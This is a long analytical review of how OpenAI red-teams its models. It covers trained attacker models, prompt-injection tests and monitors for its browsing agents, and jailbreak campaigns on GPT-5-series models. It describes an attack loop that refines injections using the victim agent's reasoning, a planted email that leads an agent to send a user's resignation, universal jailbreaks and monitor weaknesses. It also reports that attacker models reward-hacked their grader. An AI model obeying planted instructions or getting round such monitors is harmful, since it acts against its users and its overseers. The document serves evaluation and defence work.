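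The evidence for the multi-step setup is weaker. Beutel and colleagues found that its attacks became more varied over the ten attempts, while the single-step attacker's did not. But average overall diversity was no higher with multi-step training, and the gain in average style diversity, from 0.56 to 0.62, was smaller than the spread between runs.

The goals were also mild, such as getting the assistant to add a link or an image, repeat a phrase, answer an unrelated question or write in a particular style. A 35% success rate on such goals does not measure how often the same attacker could make an assistant send someone's private messages to a stranger.

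### Results on jailbreaks

The jailbreak experiment used 5,000 training goals and 654 test goals. An attack counted as successful if the moderation model scored GPT-4 Turbo's answer above 0.5. In this experiment, the researchers could compare their method with two earlier ones. The first, plain reinforcement learning following Perez and colleagues, used the moderation score as the reward and included the length penalty. The second, the "curiosity" method of Hong and colleagues, also penalised attacks that resembled those in recent batches.

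| Attacker | Success rate | Overall diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with one example, no attack training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 96% ± 5 | 0.02 ± 0.02 | 0.05 ± 0.07 |
| Curiosity | 69% ± 42 | 0.08 ± 0.02 | 0.21 ± 0.09 |
| Single-step training with generated rewards | 89% ± 5 | 0.11 ± 0.01 | 0.31 ± 0.04 |
| Multi-step training | 86% ± 9 | 0.15 ± 0.03 | 0.38 ± 0.14 |
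| Multi-step training with style reward | 79% ± 13 | 0.14 ± 0.02 | 0.48 ± 0.04 |

The first two rows show the original problem, with one attacker that varies its attacks but fails and another that succeeds but repeats itself. The full method's success rate is 17 percentage points lower than that of plain reinforcement learning, but its style diversity is 0.48 rather than 0.05. The curiosity method did worse on diversity, and its results varied greatly between runs. *DiveR-CT* (2024) reports a related weakness, that rewards for differing from past attacks can encourage diversity at first but become less effective as training continues.

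However, the 79% does not measure how often the attacker achieved its assigned goal. When Beutel and colleagues scored the attacks against the specific criterion for each goal, the success rate was 0% for plain reinforcement learning, 1% for curiosity, 15% for single-step training and 3% for the multi-step attackers. The researchers acknowledge that the attackers had learned to trigger the moderation model with prompts that mostly did not match their assigned goals.

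The printed examples show this. Whatever its goal, the plain attacker asked how to stage a fake ransomware attack for a crime film. When the goal was to get the model to justify running someone over, the full method's attacker asked how hackers "run the car over the bank" in a fictional heist. The words about the car make no sense there, but they probably increased F by making the prompt more similar to the example. In another test, with one run per setting, F increased diversity more than the generated criteria did.

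The generated goals worked much better for prompt injection, where the criterion was the only measure of success, than for jailbreaks, where the attacker could satisfy an easier grader instead.

Plain reinforcement learning and multi-step training both succeeded 100% of the time if only the best of the ten attempts for each goal counted. A worst-case score, like those in later system cards, would therefore not show whether an attacker had one trick or many. That difference would matter once OpenAI trained the defender to resist the trick.

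### Limits the researchers state

Beutel and colleagues acknowledge that diversity is hard to measure. The curiosity attacks seemed varied by their metrics but were "fairly uniform to the human eye". Researchers also have no agreed way to measure how realistic an attack is, and methods rest on different assumptions about which attacks are worth finding. The results varied considerably between training runs and were sensitive to reward design.

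The researchers describe reward hacking, in which the attacker exploits the grader instead of the defender, as an open problem. They saw anecdotal signs that narrower criteria reduced it. But they tested the attacker with the same kinds of grader they used to train it, so an attacker that had learned to fool the grader would also score well in the tests.

### What people contribute

Ahmad and colleagues first explain that OpenAI chooses testers according to what it wants to learn. Its staff ask which risks a system might create, for whom, and who might cause them. OpenAI gave priority to natural sciences, cybersecurity and autonomous behaviour for GPT-4, while misinformation and bias in images mattered more for DALL-E 3. The company may recruit individual experts, academic groups or specialist firms, or hold public competitions.

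OpenAI's teams usually set the first priorities because they know the model and have seen early test results. Outside testers can then refine or widen those priorities. This is practical, but OpenAI may fail to recruit experts on risks that nobody there has considered. It has partly addressed this with an open call for experts in various fields to join its Red Teaming Network.

Earlier access means testing a less realistic version of the product. As with GPT-4o, testing an early version helps development more than it helps measure the safety of the finished product. A later version with safeguards is more realistic, but it may still lack account enforcement and other responses to misuse. Only the released product has all the protections, and by then customers are already using it. Testers can run large numbers of prompts through the API, while the app shows them what an ordinary user would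 see.

After a campaign, OpenAI has to decide whether each troubling example breaks an existing policy. If no policy covers it, the company must decide whether to write one or change how it wants the model to behave. It can then use the testers' prompts as seeds for a larger automated test, as it did for DALL-E 3. Sometimes a finding leads to a new test. After red-teamers discovered that GPT-4 could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, OpenAI tested whether the model could encrypt a message that another model could read.

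An automated attacker would have struggled to start from there, because Beutel and colleagues' method requires a goal and a criterion before the first attack. Red-teamers also found that GPT-4o sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. Once people have noticed such a problem, a model can easily turn it into a goal. A model might also think of it while brainstorming, but neither paper tests whether generated goals uncover risks that people have missed.

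Human testing is slow and expensive, according to Ahmad and colleagues, and a campaign covers only the model versions that existed at the time. Reading harmful material can hurt testers, so they need fair pay and mental health support. Leaked findings can help attackers, and early access may give some testers an unfair advantage in their own research or business. As models become more robust, breaking them also takes people more effort. Ahmad and colleagues add that red-teaming needs thresholds set by outsiders and some accountability for the risks it uncovers, which more testers alone would not provide.

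### The proposed division of labour

Together, the papers assign people to find new kinds of problem and judge difficult cases, and attacker models to produce many attacks on problems that someone has already described. Ahmad and colleagues hope that automation will let people concentrate on the most valuable areas and spend less time reading unpleasant material. OpenAI planned to use the generated attacks both to evaluate models and to make them safer.

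The boundary is less clear in the experiments. GPT-4 Turbo did part of the creative work by inventing the prompt-injection goals, while the jailbreak goals came from prompts that people had written.

Neither Beutel and colleagues nor Ahmad and colleagues report that OpenAI used the trained attacker to test a model before release or to train a model it released. The experiments used GPT-4 Turbo, already a commercial product, as a research target. OpenAI's announcement mentions the o1 models only as the subject of an external red-teaming campaign.

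In an earlier OpenAI experiment, described in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (April 2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an attacker that hid instructions in search results. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer as if those instructions were absent.

OpenAI has used increasingly strong attacker models in training every production model since GPT-5.2, according to *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026). The paper classes the 2024 attacker among earlier efforts with narrow goals and few environments. *GPT-Red*'s own attackers still often settled on a narrow set of strategies when they trained against a single defender.

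## Operator, ChatGPT agent and Atlas: automated attacks on browsing agents

Beutel and colleagues tested their trained attacker on a research setup in which an assistant read planted text. Two months after they published, OpenAI released Operator, which was exposed to the same kind of attack. Operator views a web browser through screenshots and controls it with a cursor and keyboard, so it can order groceries, book a table or sort a user's email. ChatGPT agent followed in July 2025 and the Atlas browser in October.

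Anyone who can put text in front of a browsing agent can attempt an indirect prompt injection, through an email, a shared document, a calendar invitation or a comment on a web page. The attacker doesn't need an OpenAI account, so OpenAI can't stop the attack by banning an account. The agent also works inside websites where the user has logged in, which lets the attacker reach things they otherwise couldn't.

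A successful prompt injection can make an agent take an action, such as sending an email or making a payment, whereas a jailbreak produces text that somebody still has to use. Testing agents for injections takes more preparation than testing a chatbot, because each attack needs a working inbox or website and a task for the agent to be doing when it reads the planted text.

### People attack Operator first

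OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) considers three sources of harm: a user who asks for something harmful, a model that makes a mistake, and a hostile website. Staff from OpenAI's safety, security and product teams first attacked a version with no safeguards, under instructions to step in before it could do any real damage. OpenAI then added some protections and gave access to external red-teamers in twenty countries, who tried jailbreaks and prompt injections.

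Testing an agent on the live web can harm bystanders, so OpenAI advised the external testers to avoid tasks with real consequences. Some of them built mock websites, databases and emails instead. OpenAI acknowledges that the testers' findings may not capture the worst risks. It doesn't report how many attacks they tried or how many worked, but it used the findings to strengthen the safeguards and to build a test for one of the safeguards.

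### Thirty-one scenarios and a monitor

To measure how well the model itself resisted prompt injections, OpenAI collected 31 "automatically checkable" scenarios from situations in which older versions of the model had at some point failed. The scoring was automated, but OpenAI reports no automated search for attacks on Operator.

| Version | Susceptibility to the 31 scenarios |
|---|---|
| Operator with no mitigations | 62% |
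| Operator with protective prompting only | 47% |
| Operator as released, January 2025 | 23% |
| Operator based on o3, May 2025 | 20% |

The 62% figure is a poor estimate of how often a typical injection would have worked, because OpenAI chose scenarios that had already worked at least once. The fall to 23% is good evidence that OpenAI fixed many known problems. It is weaker evidence that the model resists new attacks, especially if OpenAI trained it on similar scenarios. OpenAI doesn't discuss whether it did.

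Each of the 31 scenarios accounts for about three percentage points, so the improvement from 23% to 20% in OpenAI's (2025) addendum on the o3 version is roughly one scenario. Some of the percentages don't correspond to a whole number of scenarios, so OpenAI probably ran each one several times.

OpenAI's staff reviewed the January version's remaining failures by hand and found only one that truly concerned them, which another safeguard caught. But in one of the card's examples of a successful defence, Operator still accepted a false account of who was giving the instruction. An email told it to take a survey. Operator told the user that the user had sent the email and requested the survey, then asked whether to proceed. Asking for confirmation prevented an immediate mistake, but a distracted user might well have clicked yes.

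A monitor caught the serious failure. It is a separate model that checks the screen and pauses Operator when it detects a possible injection. OpenAI tested it on 77 injection attempts from red-teaming sessions. It missed one, a borderline case that did not work on Operator, for a recall of 99%. Its precision, the share of alarms raised by real attacks, was 90%.

OpenAI also ran the monitor on 13,704 harmless screens from normal use, and it flagged 46 of them, or about 1 in 300. If a task takes 50 screens and false alarms are independent, the monitor would interrupt about 15% of harmless tasks. Its precision would also be lower than 90% in ordinary use, because attacks are much rarer there than in a test set. If 1 screen in 10,000 contained an attack, the monitor would raise about 34 false alarms for every real one, and users might learn to dismiss its warnings.

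After red-teamers found new attacks in one session, OpenAI raised the monitor's recall from 79% to 99% in a day. Such a quick repair is an advantage over retraining the agent, but the monitor had been missing about a fifth of the attacks until people found them. OpenAI doesn't say whether any of the 77 attempts were new to the monitor when it scored 99%, so that score may mostly reflect attacks the company had already seen.

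Four months later, OpenAI moved Operator to o3 but left the monitor unchanged, calling it the primary layer of defence. OpenAI published no new test of the monitor with o3.

In March 2025 OpenAI also offered Operator's model to developers, who could run it outside a browser. OpenAI warned that prompt injections could do more damage there because the model might control a whole computer. Developers red-teamed this version for jailbreaks, harmful mistakes and missed confirmations. OpenAI's summary of their work does not mention prompt injection.

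### Prompt injections against ChatGPT agent

ChatGPT agent combined Operator's browser with a text-based browser, a terminal for running code, and connections to services such as Google Drive. With these extra tools, a successful prompt injection could do more harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) contains four tests of whether the model resists prompt injections, and higher scores are better on all four.

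| Test | ChatGPT agent | Operator (GPT-4o) | Operator (o3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions in the text browser, synthetic examples | 99.5% | – | – |
| Planted instructions in the visual browser, from red-teaming | 95% | 82% | 89% |
| Theft of data already in the conversation | 78% | 75% | 80% |
| Theft of data that the agent must first fetch | 67% | 58% | 75% |

The new agent was better than both versions of Operator at ignoring irrelevant instructions, but worse than the o3 version on both tests of data theft. It failed the last test in a third of cases. OpenAI does not explain the decline.

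The highest score comes from the synthetic examples. The gap between 99.5% and 95% is consistent with generated attacks being easier to resist than those people had found, but it may have other causes, since the two tests of planted instructions used different browsers. OpenAI doesn't explain how it generated the examples or whether they changed in response to the agent.

These scores are for the model alone. The product also had monitors, requests for confirmation, and a "watch mode" that paused the agent on sensitive sites if the user stopped paying attention. OpenAI turned off ChatGPT's memory in the agent so that an attacker could not steal from it, and limited the terminal's network access mainly to downloading images and approved datasets. Such restrictions still work after an attack on the model succeeds. But OpenAI doesn't report results with all these protections in place, so readers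 can't estimate how many of the thefts would have succeeded against a real user.

Several cybersecurity organisations and OpenAI's own staff red-teamed the agent by hand for injections that could steal data. OpenAI withheld the details to avoid helping future attackers. That is a good reason to keep the attacks secret, but OpenAI could have published the number of attempts and successes without revealing how the attacks worked.

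A later government test found a weakness that the four scores could not have revealed. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which had early access to the agent, continued testing it after release and found two new security flaws. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI at first thought attackers could not exploit these conventional software flaws, but then combined them with a hijacking attack on the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, it could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

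OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI had used ChatGPT agent to help find them, but the attack depended on people who understood both software security and AI agents. A test that only checks whether a model obeys planted text would miss the software flaws.

### Outside tests of the biological safeguards

As a precaution, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology, so it also had to test whether users could get dangerous help from it. Sixteen red-teamers with relevant PhDs tried to find universal jailbreaks, which work across many prohibited requests without being redesigned for each one.

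They made 179 submissions, 110 of which they considered unsafe. Sixteen exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. Before release, OpenAI either patched each of these or decided on review that its rules allowed the content. It doesn't report how many it patched, so readers can't tell how many were weaknesses and how many were disagreements over policy.

OpenAI turned difficult prompts from this campaign into a test of the model's refusals. The agent gave a safe answer 88% of the time, against 78% for o4-mini. On a separate set of hard cases, which included jailbreaks that an earlier monitor had missed, the biology monitor caught 84% of the dangerous answers. The two failure rates can't be multiplied to conclude that only about 2% of attacks get past both layers, because the test sets differ and a prompt that gets past the model may also be more likely to get past the monitor.

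FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, spent 40 hours over two weeks testing the agent and found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which got past some layers of the safeguards but not all. It concluded that the agent seemed more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested comparably. The card also warns that the safeguards rely heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, which could become a single point of failure.

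The UK's AI Security Institute had grey-box access, or partial inside access, which let it read the monitors' reasoning and OpenAI's policy wording. Over four rounds of attacks and fixes, it found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI patched all seven and planned to give the institute the updated system for further testing.

OpenAI later disclosed that the institute had used both manual and automated techniques to find universal jailbreaks against the monitors. The card did not mention automation in this work. The institute produced more than a dozen vulnerability reports over the longer collaboration, which also covered GPT-5. Some concerned simple gaps in the product's configuration that let harmful content enter or leave unmoderated.

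AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* points out that once OpenAI has fixed everything the testers found, it is unclear how hard it would be to find something else. The institute's experience partly answers this. By the end of the collaboration, it needed sophisticated techniques to beat the full system, and it triggered many moderation flags while developing an attack. OpenAI had turned off account bans for the institute, but an ordinary attacker would probably be banned before finishing. This is evidence that attacks had become harder, though an attacker with many accounts might be able to continue despite the bans.

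### An attacker trained to hijack Atlas

Atlas was a web browser with ChatGPT built in, and its agent mode could act on sites where the user had logged in. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) referred readers to the ChatGPT agent system card, published three months earlier, for information on safety testing. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, criticised the launch for giving little detail about prompt injection. Fortune (2025) reported that October that Stuckey, OpenAI's security chief, had said publicly that the problem remained unsolved. In December, Fortune (2025) reported that several outside researchers had manipulated the agent soon after the launch with a few words hidden in a Google Doc or a clipboard link.

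OpenAI announced its own automated attacks on Atlas on 22 December in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a company blog post rather than a system card. The post describes an attacker model that OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to find prompt injections against the browser agent.

The attacker works through a loop before it commits to an attack:

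1. It proposes an injection.
2. A simulator runs the victim agent as if it had come across that injection during a task.
3. The simulator returns a full trace of the agent's reasoning and actions.
4. The attacker uses the trace to revise the injection, then runs the simulation again.

Suppose an attacker is trying to make an agent email a pancake recipe to a stranger, while the user wants only a summary of unread messages. The first injection fails, and the trace shows that the agent read the planted message but dismissed it because the sender was unfamiliar. The attacker can use this to change the apparent sender in its next attempt. A bare report of failure would not have shown what to change. Beutel and colleagues' attacker was in roughly that position, since it received scores but not the defender's answers.

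OpenAI trained the attacker with reinforcement learning over this whole loop, so the attacker can improve both its first proposals and its revisions. OpenAI chose this method partly because an action such as a bank transfer takes many steps, and the attacker learns only at the end whether it has succeeded. It also trained its most capable language models as attackers, expecting them to become stronger with each generation.

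The internal attacker can see the agent's full reasoning, which gives it a large advantage over outsiders, who can't. This makes it more useful for finding weaknesses early, but its success rate, if OpenAI had published one, would not measure how often an outside attacker could succeed.

### What the attacker found and how OpenAI used it

Most earlier automated attacks caused simple failures, such as making an agent produce a certain phrase or take one unintended step. OpenAI reports that the new attacker could lead the agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or hundreds of steps. In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacker plants an email containing instructions in the user's inbox. When the user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent finds the email, follows the instructions and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive.

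The agent is supposed to ask for confirmation before sending certain emails. OpenAI's description of the attack does not mention such a request, so it is unclear whether the attack would also have bypassed that safeguard.

OpenAI also saw attack strategies that had not appeared in its human red-teaming campaign or in outside reports. This is the most important claim in the post, because a year earlier the company had complained that automated attackers often repeated known tricks or invented new ones that failed. The claim supports using automation to discover new ways of causing a known kind of harm, but it doesn't show that the attacker can discover a kind nobody has considered, since people already knew that an agent might send an email its user didn't want.

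The claim is hard to assess further because OpenAI doesn't report how many new strategies it found, how it decided they were new, or how much effort went into the human campaign. The attacker may have found strategies that skilled people would have missed, or it may have had far more attempts.

OpenAI trained updated versions of the agent against its best automated attacker, focusing on the attacks that worked at the time, and released a newly trained version to all Atlas users. It also used traces of the attacks to improve its monitors and the safety instructions that the model receives. When OpenAI sees outsiders using a new technique, it can imitate it in the same training process and train the agent against it.

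The post gives no attack success rates from before or after this training. Even if OpenAI had shown that its attacker now failed, the agent might only have learned to recognise the kinds of attack that attacker produces. Ruling this out requires testing the agent against a held-out attacker, whose attacks were not used in training.

OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company aims to make attacks harder and more expensive. This is a sensible aim, but email makes it difficult to achieve. If an injection works once in 1,000 attempts and an attacker emails it to 100,000 people whose agents read it, about 100 of them become victims.

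OpenAI advised users to keep the agent logged out where possible, check confirmations carefully and give narrow instructions. An attack that outside researchers reported in 2025 illustrates the risk of broad instructions. OpenAI said the attack worked half the time in testing when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails and check every relevant source.

### The Atlas attacker and later system cards

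OpenAI had published its card for GPT-5.2, *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), eleven days before the Atlas post. In the prompt-injection section, OpenAI tests only known attacks, taken from the same data it used for training, and warns that the results overstate robustness. The corresponding sections of the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) and the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) also cover known attacks.

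These three sections report high scores on old prompt-injection attacks but don't mention the Atlas attacker or describe OpenAI's search for new attacks. OpenAI later disclosed that it had used attacker models in training every production model since GPT-5.2.

*OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (TechRepublic, 2026) reported that OpenAI added results from a trained attacker to the GPT-5.6 card in August 2026. The attacks came from GPT-Red, a later model that OpenAI also used to write injections for GPT-5.6's training. By then OpenAI was about to close Atlas. *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (Stan, 2026) reported that Atlas would close on 9 August and that the agent's browsing would move into the ChatGPT desktop app, where the agent would still have to read pages and emails written by strangers.

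## GPT-5 to GPT-5.5: expert, outside and automated testing in one card

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, three weeks after ChatGPT agent. It includes a fast model for ordinary questions and a reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, for harder ones. The GPT-5 system card reports more than 9,000 hours of work by over 400 external testers and experts, an average of about 22 hours each.

OpenAI grouped the campaigns by whether testers used an internal research platform, the API that developers build on, or ChatGPT. It designed each campaign to test a different hypothesis about the model's safety.

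| Campaign | Attackers | Target | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent attack planning | 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence and security | gpt-5-thinking, compared with o3 | By hand | Testers rated gpt-5-thinking safer 65.1% of the time |
| Prompt injection in the product | Two outside groups, for two weeks | ChatGPT's connectors and safeguards | Expert testing | 47 findings, 10 of them notable |
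| Eighteen areas of harm | Microsoft's AI Red Team, with more than 70 experts, for several weeks | Successive versions of gpt-5-thinking | By hand and automated | On a par with o3 or better in most areas |
| Prompt injection benchmark | Gray Swan | gpt-5-thinking and competing models | Automated | Attacks succeeded 56.8% of the time with ten attempts |
| Biological jailbreaks | 19 people with biology PhDs, for 380 hours | gpt-5-thinking in ChatGPT | By hand | 46 submissions, 3 of them partial successes |
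| Biological safeguards | UK AI Security Institute | The model and its safeguards | By hand and automated | Several jailbreaks of the model, one of which beat every layer |

### Violence and prompt injection

The testers in the violence campaign wrote prompts from their professional experience and compared the two models' answers without knowing which model wrote each one. OpenAI attributes gpt-5-thinking's advantage partly to a new training method called safe completion, which teaches the model to give as much help as it safely can instead of choosing between full compliance and refusal. As a result, its answers contained less of the detail that someone planning an attack would need. By contrast, o1's longer, more detailed answers had counted against it in Gray Swan's 2024 competition.

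The 65.1% figure supports the conclusion that gpt-5-thinking is safer than o3 on this subject. Like OpenAI's earlier side-by-side comparisons, it doesn't measure how often either model gave dangerous help.

The two groups that tested prompt injection attacked ChatGPT's connectors, which let the model read a user's email, files and calendar. Because they attacked the product, they could find faults in the surrounding software as well as in the model. OpenAI developed fixes for the most serious findings before release and planned further tests. The campaign is good evidence that ChatGPT had weaknesses of this kind shortly before launch, but the count of 47 is weak evidence of how many remained.

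### Who ran the automation

The GPT-5 card's section on prompt injection has "automated" in its heading, and the automated tools OpenAI names there belonged to Microsoft and Gray Swan. OpenAI had published its own method for training an attacker nine months earlier, but it doesn't report using such an attacker on GPT-5.

Microsoft used PyRIT, its open-source toolkit for attacking AI systems, to produce about a million adversarial conversations, or about 55,000 for each area of harm. The areas ranged from malware and biological weapons to harassment and emotional dependence on the model. PyRIT can rewrite a prompt in many ways, send each version to the target and have another model score the answers.

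Microsoft found that gpt-5-thinking strongly resisted generic, single-message jailbreaks. Tailored attacks over several messages sometimes worked, but they took a lot of effort and produced limited help. The team also thought the model should get better at recognising users in mental or emotional distress.

These findings are useful because they describe where the model was weak, but OpenAI publishes no success rates from the million conversations, which could include many near-copies of the same few attacks. Microsoft is an outside tester, but it has a stake in the result because it is a major investor in OpenAI and sells access to its models.

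Gray Swan's benchmark used attacks from Shade, the company's automated attack platform. OpenAI describes gpt-5-thinking's performance as state of the art, and the model had the lowest attack success rate in the comparison. An attacker with ten attempts still succeeded in more than half the cases. The benchmark supports the claim that GPT-5 was harder to hijack than its competitors, but it doesn't show that an agent running on GPT-5 could safely manage an inbox unsupervised.

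### Attacks on the biological safeguards

OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking as High capability in biology and used much the same safeguards as for ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes how teams of experts test these safeguards end to end by trying to get past all of them, as a determined attacker would.

The 19 biologists had to find jailbreaks that worked across every stage of making a biological weapon. Evaluators judged three of the biologists' 46 submissions to be partial successes, and the safety monitors blocked those three. The share that caused concern, about 7%, is close to the 9% in the ChatGPT agent campaign, although the evaluators may not have applied the same standard. OpenAI could reasonably conclude that a biologist with 20 hours would probably fail, but that conclusion does not extend to a group with months to work.

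OpenAI also brought in specialist testing companies and ran campaigns that paid people to find new jailbreaks in ChatGPT or the API. It then patched the weaknesses they found. In September 2025, OpenAI said its testing of the biological safeguards had taken more than 5,000 hours over three campaigns.

The UK institute had been attacking these safeguards since May. It received the monitors' reasoning, the wording of OpenAI's policies, prototypes of the safeguards, and versions of the model with some guardrails removed. OpenAI could also switch off individual protections, which let the institute test one layer at a time.

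The institute found several jailbreaks that overcame gpt-5-thinking's refusals without making its answers less capable. OpenAI's monitor flagged the output of most of them. One jailbreak got past every layer of safeguards, and OpenAI was still patching it when the card came out. The company was relying on account bans to stop ordinary attackers from developing it.

OpenAI later explained that the two teams met about once a week and that it sorted the institute's vulnerability reports by the repair they needed. Some required engineering changes to the product, some exposed faults in how the system enforced OpenAI's policies, and others led to extra training for the classifiers. OpenAI then built special configurations so that the institute could attack the repaired parts.

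It also collected the institute's universal jailbreaks against the monitors into a set and used the set to measure improvements. Such a set is useful for checking that known jailbreaks stay blocked, but it is a static test, even though the institute found the jailbreaks by adapting its attacks, some of which were automated.

This campaign gives the strongest evidence about the safeguards of any GPT-5 campaign, because skilled attackers with inside knowledge tested them again after each repair. Attacks became harder during the collaboration, but the jailbreak that got past every layer shows that the system could still be breached when OpenAI released GPT-5.

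### Fixed jailbreak tests reach their limit

OpenAI released several new versions of GPT-5 over the following months and relied mostly on fixed tests to check their resistance to jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (November 2025) reports no new red-teaming campaign. It describes the protections as largely the same as GPT-5's and gives updated scores.

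The only jailbreak test in the addendum is an adaptation of StrongReject. It wraps a known jailbreak around a request from OpenAI's disallowed content tests, and a grader checks the answer against the company's policy. A month later, in the GPT-5.2 card, OpenAI found the test "highly saturated", meaning most scores were too close to the maximum to distinguish between models. It removed the prompts that all its models, including the older GPT-4o, consistently handled safely.

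| Model | Full test, November 2025 | Filtered test, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 0.974 | – |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.967 | 0.959 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | – | 0.975 |
| GPT-5 Instant, August version | 0.683 | – |
| GPT-5 Instant, October version | 0.850 | 0.850 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | – | 0.878 |

Filtering should lower the score of any model that had failed at least once, because it removes only successes. GPT-5.1 Thinking's score fell as expected. If filtering explains the whole change, OpenAI removed about a fifth of the prompts. That should also have lowered GPT-5.1 Instant's score to about 0.970 and that of the October version of GPT-5 Instant to about 0.814. Neither score changed, so OpenAI may have copied them from the November card. In that case, the December table compares results from two different tests.

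The reasoning models had little room left to improve on the test, but it still showed that GPT-5.2 Instant, one of the faster models, was less robust than GPT-5.1 Instant. OpenAI traced some of the failures to the grader. It traced the rest to weaker refusals of requests about illicit activity and promised to investigate those refusals.

OpenAI gave jailbreak scores less weight for its coding models. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 0.967, the same as GPT-5.1 Thinking. Its successor, GPT-5.2-Codex, scored lower, which OpenAI considered acceptable because it did not expect people to use the model for conversation. That reasoning is sensible for harms such as harassment, but less convincing for malware, which an attacker would want from a coding model.

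The baseline safety chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) has no jailbreak test. OpenAI includes conversational tests of disallowed content there but says they don't reflect the real risks of a coding model. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High capability in cybersecurity.

### High scores against known injections

Scores on the fixed prompt-injection tests neared the maximum at about the same time. OpenAI used two of these tests in the GPT-5.2 card. Agent JSK hides instructions in simulated email connectors, and PlugInject hides them in the results of function calls, which are a model's requests to other software. The Agent JSK score rose from 0.575 for GPT-5.1 Instant to 0.997 for GPT-5.2 Instant.

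Training on similar attacks is the most likely explanation for such a large jump within a month, since both tests came from OpenAI's training data. GPT-5.2 might have learned to recognise the style of those attacks without becoming much better at resisting others.

OpenAI repeated the connector test in the next two cards, apparently under a plainer name. It retested the older reasoning models each time.

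| Card | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 0.811 | 0.978 | – | – |
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 0.781 | 0.979 | 0.998 | – |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 0.649 | 0.971 | 0.998 | 0.963 |

GPT-5.1's score fell by 0.16 between December and April. Either the model changed after release or the test became harder, perhaps because of new prompts or a new grader. The drop is larger than any difference between the three newer models, so scores are comparable only within a row.

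In the April row, GPT-5.5 failed on 3.7% of the attacks, about 18 times GPT-5.4's rate of 0.2%. OpenAI doesn't discuss the decline. The April card also omits the warning that the test came from training data. It omits the function-call test too, on which GPT-5.4 had scored 0.978, down from GPT-5.2's 0.996.

The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, called OpenAI's analysis inadequate and argued that a test on which a model scores 99.8% is too easy to be realistic. Gray Swan's result supports this criticism, because its automated attacks had hijacked gpt-5-thinking within ten attempts in more than half of cases. OpenAI seems unlikely to have almost eliminated the problem seven months later. But the two tests use different attacks and measures, so comparing them can't show how much progress OpenAI had made.

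### Attackers that adapt during the conversation

Before launching GPT-5.4 in March 2026, OpenAI replaced its version of StrongReject with a harder test. Each attack now runs over several messages, and the attacker can probe the model, change tactics and escalate. If pancake recipes were forbidden, for example, an attacker might first ask why cooks rest batter, then which ingredients make it rise. If the model answered both but refused to give quantities, the attacker could ask it to correct a recipe with the wrong amount of flour.

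Each request in such a conversation may look harmless on its own. A test that makes one forbidden request using one known trick can't reveal this weakness, which Microsoft had already noticed in gpt-5-thinking.

The attack strategies came from red-teaming exercises, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) adds that these were internal. OpenAI doesn't explain whether people or models devised the strategies, or what writes the attacker's messages during the test. A model probably writes these messages, since the test has to run many adaptive conversations against each new version. If so, the test combines an automated attacker with tactics that OpenAI already knew.

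GPT-5.2 Thinking scored only 0.016 higher than GPT-5.1 Thinking on the older test, filtered StrongReject, but OpenAI found a large improvement between the same two models on the new multi-turn test. It found a smaller improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. According to thezvi, GPT-5.5 then did slightly worse than GPT-5.4, and an attacker who cared enough would still succeed.

OpenAI reports the worst-case defender success rate for this jailbreak test, and GPT-5.5 Instant scored lower than GPT-5.3 Instant. OpenAI described the result as directional, partly because it was still revising the test. That caution is justified, but OpenAI had no better jailbreak score to report. The test also did not include the High-capability safeguards for biology and cybersecurity that OpenAI released with the model.

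OpenAI had introduced another kind of simulated adversary shortly before, ahead of GPT-5.3 Instant. In these tests, a simulated user holds a long conversation about mental health, emotional reliance or self-harm, and the conversation changes with the model's answers. OpenAI adopted the method partly because older tests in these areas had become saturated.

Here the score is the share of the model's replies that follow policy. On self-harm, it was 0.977 for GPT-5.4 and 0.937 for GPT-5.5. If failures were independent, a ten-reply conversation would contain at least one bad reply about 21% of the time with GPT-5.4 and 48% with GPT-5.5. Real failures probably cluster in a few difficult conversations, which would make both figures lower. Still, a per-reply score makes long conversations look safer than a worst-case score would.

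### A universal jailbreak in six hours

The GPT-5.4 card's chapter on cybersecurity safeguards reports no outside attempts to break them, but the GPT-5.5 card reports several. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse clearly harmful requests and added two monitors. A fast classifier picks out conversations about cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model determines whether to block the answer.

The UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak that got the model to give prohibited help with every malicious cyber request OpenAI had provided. The jailbreak also worked when the model acted as an agent over several steps. OpenAI reports that the attack took six hours of expert red-teaming to develop.

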